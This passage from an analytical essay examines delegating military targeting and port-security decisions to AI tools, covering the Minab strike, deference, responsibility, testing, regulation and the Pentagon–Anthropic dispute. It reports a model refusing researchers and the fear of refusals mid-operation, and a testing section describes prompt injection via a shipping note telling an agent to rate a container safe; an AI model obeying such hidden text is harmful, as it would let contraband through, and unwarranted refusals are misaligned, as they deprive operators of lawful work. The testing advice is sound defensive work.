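Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

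| Failure at Minab | Reported change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The main database had an outdated classification | Maven can flag inconsistencies | Maven cannot correct the database |
| A correction stayed in an unconnected system | Analysts see more public information | No reported link between the two systems |
| Planners had little time | Staff must refresh planned targets | No reported minimum review time |
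| The civilian-harm team did not review the site | None reported | Central Command's team had shrunk to one person |
| Staff expected software to warn them | Maven now gives some warnings | No published rate of missed errors |

The machine check addresses the most direct cause of the error, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. It could also help staff focus their limited review time on the targets most likely to be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 targets are civilian sites, and the software flags 8 of them along with 5% of the 990 sound targets, staff have about 58 targets to examine. At half an hour each, that takes 29 hours, which three people could finish in a day. Without the software, they would need 500 hours to examine all 1,000 targets.

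The two civilian sites the software missed could now be in more danger. Staff who wrongly expected warnings before would now have a reason to expect them, and they may treat a missing flag as proof that a target is sound. They need to know how often the check misses an error, and someone should still examine a random sample of unflagged targets.

The check also needs information that differs from the original record. If it compares a ten-year-old classification with an image of the same age, it may find no conflict. Even recent images may not be enough. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a military target in 69% of trials in a test by the company Vals, although the photographs showed the dividing wall. A school's website or a call to someone who knows the town might be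 a better check than a second program analyzing the same picture.

Central Command could test the new software on its own target list as it stood on 27 February, which it already knows contained one school. An independent team could search the list by hand for other civilian sites, without seeing the software's results, and then count how many of them the software had flagged. This count would be more informative than the number of anomalies the software has caught so far, because that number leaves out the ones it missed.

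## Deciding what to delegate and what to keep

Even if Central Command ran that test and the new software flagged every civilian site on the old list, commanders would still have to decide whether their staff should *defer* to the software, that is, act on its answer without forming their own judgment. The port faces the same choice whenever its tool ranks the day's containers. If the director doesn't decide in advance, the supervisor on duty will, probably by habit.

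### The case for deferring

Accuracy is the obvious reason to defer to the tool. Suppose the port's tool and its supervisor each judge 1,000 containers whose contents later become known. The tool gets 50 wrong and the supervisor gets 120 wrong, including 20 that the tool also gets wrong. They disagree on 130 containers, and the tool is right about 100 of those. If she overrules it every time they disagree, the port makes 120 mistakes instead of 50. Overruling helps only if she can identify a group of cases where she is right more often than the tool.

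Tools also save time and don't get tired. A scoring program can score 400 containers before a person finishes the first manifest, and it applies the same rule at 4 am as at noon. Language models are less consistent, since they may give different answers when asked the same question again.

Some philosophers accept deferring to a system even when nobody can explain how it reached its answer. Wood and colleagues describe Fritz's *Deference to Opaque Systems and Morally Exemplary Decisions* (2024) as a general defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions. Ross compares opaque systems with human experts. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because the port's director already trusts a structural engineer whose calculations she can't follow.

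Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out the medical argument for using accurate tools that nobody can explain, then criticises it. Doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody understands, and if a hospital rejects an accurate tool because its results can't be explained, some patients will go undiagnosed. A court similarly justifies its procedure as fair on the grounds that it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. More careful defenders of the argument require more than a good test score. They would reject a program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces, however well it scored, because experts have no reason to think faces are evidence of crime.

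Buijsman replies that an accurate tool doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually decides whether to follow it. In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a tool that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, while people without the tool scored 55.5%, because those with the tool usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate tool did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one.

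Someone who favours deferring to the tool could use these results to argue that, if people spoil good advice, the port could take them out of the routine cases. But Buijsman also points out that organisations use explanations to repair a process after a mistake. If the tool passes a container of explosives, the staff need to know whether the cause was a blank field, an unusual shipper or a fault in the model. Otherwise they can only retrain the model without knowing whether that will fix the problem.

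Consistency also has a drawback. An error in a program affects every shift at every port that bought it, whereas a tired supervisor may make a bad decision on one night.

### The case for keeping the decision

No test can show that a tool has the right exchange rate between cargo delay and injuries, because there is no correct answer to score it against. The director is better placed than a supplier to choose the rate, because the port's owners can question and replace a director who chooses badly. Supporters of deference can reply that people's values are also inconsistent, and that a program at least applies one rate to everybody. That is a good reason for the director to write the chosen rate down.

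Unfamiliar situations are a second reason for caution. Buijsman cites Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. Nobody had foreseen this error, and a driver would rarely make it. People do badly in new situations too, as the Air Force staff did with problems outside their training. It matters whether anyone notices that the situation is new. A guard who sees a ferry approach without lights knows that something is odd, even if she doesn't know what to do. A predictor may return a score for that ferry in the same format as for any other, unless its designers have made it flag cases unlike its past data.

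*Bearing the Moral Weight* argues that people have a responsibility for one another, and that handing high-stakes decisions to AI weakens that responsibility and risks degrading human dignity. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate tool. The other side can answer that a person harmed by a careless official is no better off because the official was human. The two sides disagree about whether having a person consider someone's case matters apart from the result. It seems to matter a great deal when deciding whether to kill someone, but little when scheduling a patrol boat.

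A War on the Rocks article proposes using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters staff that produces information, while keeping the part that coordinates the information and answers for it largely intact. Commanders would still decide how much risk to accept. The article recommends a trial in one headquarters first, because a smaller staff may not cope when a network fails or a section chief is lost.

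### Is the person who approves responsible?

The person who approves an action can be blamed for mistakes without having had much control. Officials often answer worries about these tools by saying that a person approves every action, which suggests that this person is in control and should take the blame.

*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) distinguishes *will-extending* systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from *will-offloading* systems, which effectively make the decision for the person. A thermostat is will-extending because its owner chose the temperature.

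More controversially, Wood says the same of some autonomous weapons. Suppose a soldier sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square. Its sensors can't reliably distinguish tanks from bulldozers, so he keeps it away from building sites and launches it at night, when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. Wood thinks the soldier controls the weapon, even if he can't call it back, because he has decided what to attack, where and when. An officer who approves a target only because software recommended it does not have control, even though no weapon would fire without his approval.

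On this view, a system low on the ladder of delegation can be worse for human control than one at the top. Wood considers the objection that an officer who sets the parameters of a target-recommending tool does the same thing as the soldier who sets up the weapon. He replies that the soldier must think through the whole engagement beforehand, while the tool's user sees its recommendation first and then reacts.

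That reply doesn't separate weapons from advisory tools as cleanly as Wood suggests. The port's director can set the values and limits for the patrol schedule in advance, so the schedule implements her decision. Wood also accepts that design and training can prevent an advisory tool from replacing its user's judgment. The better test is whether a person chose the tool's goals and understood the tool well enough to foresee the results.

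Another of Wood's examples makes the officer harder to excuse. Wood says that a man who fires blindly into the air still controls his gun but uses that control negligently. An officer who signs without reading could also be negligent, since he was free to refuse.

It therefore makes sense to hold an approver responsible for an error if she had the authority to refuse, knew the tool's limits, and had the time and information to find the error. If she met these conditions and signed without looking, she is at fault for not looking. But suppose the port's director gives the supervisor 1,000 recommendations to approve in a shift, with 29 seconds and one screen for each. If a bomb gets through, the supervisor will have signed the approval, but the director will have decided how little time and information she had. Disciplining her would leave the next supervisor in the same position.

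Many people may share the responsibility. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, describes agency as distributed across people and networked systems in several places. The Minab strike involved people who maintained the database, reviewed the targets and cut the civilian-harm team. When many people contribute, each can blame another. An organisation can reduce this problem by naming in advance who is responsible for the data, the choice of tool, the weights and the time allowed for review.

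### Six questions for each decision

It might seem that people should delegate small decisions and keep important ones. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* objects that people are willing to delegate some high-stakes decisions if it is done properly. The size of the stakes is therefore only one of six things to ask about:

1. Can the decision be undone? If the port can cheaply reverse a bad choice, it can let a tool choose and correct the result later.
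2. How much harm would an error do? The planner should also count how often the error could happen, because a small mistake in 400 containers a day may matter more than a large one every ten years.
3. Does feedback arrive soon enough to learn from? Without it, nobody will notice when the tool starts to go wrong.
4. Can a person check the advice in the time available? If not, the organisation has to slow down or set firm limits beforehand. A hurried signature adds little.
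5. Does the choice turn on disputed values? If it does, someone who answers to the people affected should set those values, though a tool can apply them.
6. Does an opponent gain from predicting it? People fall into habits, and an attacker with a copy of a fixed program can work out its answers. A program that draws at random from well-chosen odds avoids both problems.

| Question | Patrol schedule | Budget set | Strike list |
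|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be undone? | Yes, the next day | Partly, at a cost | No |
| Harm from one error | Usually small | Large, over years | Deaths |
| Feedback | Quick on crew hours, rare on attacks | Slow | Late and incomplete |
| Can a person check in time? | Yes | Yes | Only if the list is short enough |
| Disputed values? | Yes, but rarely reopened | Yes | Yes |
| Does an opponent gain? | Yes, a great deal | Somewhat | Yes |

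#### The patrol schedule

The port can delegate the daily random draw of patrol routes, because a supervisor who picks the routes herself will probably develop a pattern. The port can also correct a poor choice the next day, and a simple calculation can confirm that crews and boats are available. The director should keep the decisions that affect the odds, such as how much each terminal is worth and which hours a boat must always cover. She should review these every few months, and immediately after a credible warning.

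Attacks are too rare to expose a bad schedule, so someone should check the patrol records for patterns. Officers also need a way to override the draw when they have information the program lacks. If they override it every week, the port should find out whether the program leaves out something relevant or the officers are returning to old habits.

#### The budget set

The port has weeks to choose its equipment, with no opponent forcing a faster decision, so speed is a poor reason to delegate. The staff can use that time to check the costs, rerun the optimiser with different likelihoods and look for options it couldn't have found. The tool can search all 41 affordable sets and report which assumptions would change the answer. The director should set the weights and make the choice, because the owners, the ferry company and the guards may reasonably disagree about what safety is worth.

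Knowing the budget helps an attacker somewhat, but he can see a fence or a patrol boat anyway. The port should protect the less visible details, such as how its network backup works and which weakness it decided to accept.

#### The strike list

A commander can't undo a strike, and may never learn who died in it. The people who were hit often can't report an error, and the military may reject the reports it does receive. Without reliable feedback, neither the staff nor the software can learn much from past strikes.

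Software can find old records, compare images and sort the targets so that staff check the doubtful ones first. People should decide which kinds of target belong on the list, how certain the identification must be and how much civilian harm they will risk, and then judge each strike. Judging each strike limits how many a headquarters can approve. Ten people doing half-hour checks in 12-hour shifts can cover 240 sites a day. A commander who wants to strike 1,000 sites a day must find more checkers or accept that most strikes will go ahead without a real check.

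Delay also leads to deaths in some battles, and an enemy may move before staff finish checking. This is a good reason to check fixed sites in advance, which staff have time to do before a planned opening attack. Staff may have to decide more quickly about a moving target that is about to attack, with narrower rules on what they can strike.

#### When the answers conflict

The answers to the six questions can't just be added into a score. For example, a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and doing nothing could sink it. The crew can't check the target properly or undo a mistaken shot, which seems to be a reason against an automatic defence, but the loss of the ship couldn't be undone either. Wood points out that a rule requiring direct human control of every attack would also forbid anti-missile systems that navies have used for decades.

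The crew can still make the important decisions earlier, by switching the system on only in dangerous waters, limiting it to fast objects heading for the ship, and keeping it off near civilian air routes. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people write the rules, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. The port can divide its work the same way. The director approves the rules for opening containers and the program applies them, but she has real control only if she understands what those rules will do.

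### What a tool must show first

Before the port relies on its container program, it should see the results of several tests, because a supplier's promise or one impressive demonstration isn't enough to justify relying on a tool. The port should also know how to switch the program off.

#### Cases it hasn't seen

The supplier should train the program on containers from earlier years and test it on later ones. A random split would be easier, but it might put shipments from the same smuggler in both groups, and the program would then only have to recognise a smuggler from its training data.

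The number of cases also limits what a test can prove. If a tool makes no errors in *n* independent cases, its error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (a standard approximation for 95% confidence). A perfect score on 300 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of 1%, which would mean ten errors a day at a port that receives 1,000 recommendations a day.

Finding enough cases can be difficult. If one mixed load in 100 contains contraband, the port must open 30,000 mixed loads at random to find about 300 with contraband. At 12 a day, that would take nearly seven years. The port will probably have to pool its records with those of other ports, whose smugglers may not behave like its own.

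#### A simple rule and unaided staff

A complicated tool should do better than a simple one. Suppose the pooled test includes 300 hidden consignments, and the program and a one-line rule each choose the same number of containers to open. The program finds 90, while the rule "open mixed loads from new shippers" finds 84. The difference of six could be luck, and the rule is free and easy to explain.

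The port should also give a random sample to experienced staff who can't see the program's scores, and another to staff who can. This would show whether the program improves the staff's decisions. The recruiters in Buijsman's example did worse with the more accurate tool, and a test of the tool alone would not have revealed that.

#### Behaviour on bad data

Test staff should deliberately damage some inputs, for example by deleting a container's weight, entering kilograms as pounds, supplying last year's map, or adding a false tip. A tool is dangerous if it returns an ordinary score for such inputs instead of withholding the score or showing a clear warning.

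Language-model agents need a further test because they may follow instructions hidden in the documents they read. In such an attack, called *prompt injection*, a smuggler could write in a shipping note that the agent should rate the container as safe. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on multi-agent systems without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100% of the time. They recommend running a simulated exercise to measure how often such attacks succeed before anyone relies on their proposed system.

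They also recommend measuring how much sooner the staff receive options, how well those options match experts' choices, and what share come with a full trail of evidence. Another measure is how much effort human oversight takes, including how often people override the system and how long they take to approve its advice. A low override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that the tool is good or that nobody is reading its advice.

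#### Records for a later audit

A useful record contains everything an investigator would need to reconstruct the decision:

- the data the tool received, with the date when someone last confirmed each item
- the version and settings of the software
- every option it produced, including those it discarded
- what the reviewer saw and how long she spent on it
- what she decided, why, and what happened afterwards

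Review times can show that staff have delegated decisions to the tool without authorisation. If the median approval takes six seconds, the port has let the tool decide, whatever its written procedure requires. If the tool is a language model, staff also need to save its answer, because running it again may produce a different one.

Someone outside the team should try to reconstruct a random sample of decisions every few months. Buijsman adds that the reasons people record should explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. "The weighbridge reading was 4 tonnes below the declared weight" meets this standard, but "The risk score was 87" does not.

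#### A named person who can stop it

Each shift needs one person who can switch the tool off without asking permission. She also needs a fallback, such as a printed patrol schedule or a simple rule for choosing containers. The port should write down when she must stop the tool, for example after a missed update or two serious errors in a week, and practise changing over to the fallback.

She is unlikely to use this power if her manager blames her for every delayed ship, so the director should announce beforehand that a reasonable stop will not count against her. The tests should start again when the supplier changes the model.

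### Rules for weapons and rules for planning tools

Most rules specific to military AI apply to weapons, so they place few limits on tools that rank, recommend and plan. Governments revise these texts, so the dates in the table identify the version of each one.

| Text | Force | Does it cover planning tools? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the Pentagon | Not if they are separate from a weapon system |
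| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons (2025) | Draft | No |
| Statements on nuclear weapons (2022 and 2024) | Political promises | In some wordings |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law | Some police and border tools, but no purely military ones |

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a program that ranks buildings for an officer to approve doesn't qualify.

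The Pentagon's January 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy aims to speed up adoption rather than set limits. It calls for contracts that let the department use AI for any lawful purpose. Agent Network began under this strategy.

The Political Declaration has a wider scope and explicitly includes decision-support systems. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. Governments that sign it say they will test military AI throughout its life, train users to avoid automation bias and keep the ability to switch systems off, but no court or inspector enforces these promises.

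The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and their mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Campaigners first asked for "meaningful human control", which some governments came to see as too political, according to Wood. The 2025 draft refers instead to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". It would require the effects of an autonomous weapon to be predictable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. The draft is not binding, and the talks do not cover tools that only advise.

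The wording of nuclear promises affects how much work states can delegate to software. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, which could include assessing whether an attack is under way. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording leaves more room for software to prepare the options and the warning behind the decision. The first version of the Political Declaration also included a promise about nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped it.

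The EU AI Act excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, but it covers certain police and border uses, such as assessing the risk posed by a traveller. The people who oversee these systems must be able to understand their limits, watch for automation bias, reject the output and stop the system. For remote face recognition, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border work. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027.

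If the invented port were in the EU, the Act would probably cover a system that matched ferry passengers' faces against a police watchlist. The police and border rules would probably not cover a program that ranks containers, because it assesses goods, not people.

Despite the gap for military planning tools, the law of armed conflict still requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to take feasible precautions before an attack, whatever software they use. But it doesn't specify how accurate a ranking program must be or how much time a reviewer must have. A reasonable objection to regulating all planning tools is that a broad rule could cover every spreadsheet in a headquarters. A narrower rule could apply to software that ranks people or places for attack and require tests, dated records and a minimum review time.

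### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also limit how a customer uses its tool. In July 2025 four American AI companies, including Anthropic, signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later asked for two exceptions to the military's use of its Claude models, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho.

The Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted two exceptions. The first was fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said current models were not reliable enough for these and would endanger soldiers and civilians. The second was mass surveillance of Americans within the United States, which it called a violation of fundamental rights. The talks collapsed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the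 Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the designation on CNBC on 20 November, in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because weapons developers are part of the Pentagon's supply chain, a product they can't use for their work is a risk to that supply chain.

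Michael's description is broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it requested. A planning tool that ranks targets for an officer's approval is not a fully autonomous weapon, so Anthropic's first exception would not cover it, but a ban on battlefield management might. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, but according to Michael, it no longer used Claude for war activities by November.

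Each side has a serious argument about who should set the limits. Elected governments answer to voters and courts, and a commander can't plan around software that may refuse a lawful order during a battle. But a product may not be reliable enough for a lawful use, and its maker may know about weaknesses that a customer hasn't found. The Pentagon could run its own tests, and it can buy from other companies. By May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies on its classified systems.

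The courts have reached different results because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the designation made under one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

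On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require evidence of hostile intent. The majority pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers, and to Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. They found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

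According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also thought Anthropic could influence the model through training and updates. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the version for government users after deployment, and Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The exclusion was still in force in mid-November. The two rulings concern how the government may exclude a supplier, and neither settles which military tasks a language model should perform.

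Any organisation that buys a planning tool can face a smaller version of this dispute. Before signing a contract, the port should ask the supplier which uses the terms forbid, which requests the model may refuse and how much notice the supplier will give of updates. Staff can then include those requests in their tests and keep a second method ready for urgent tasks.
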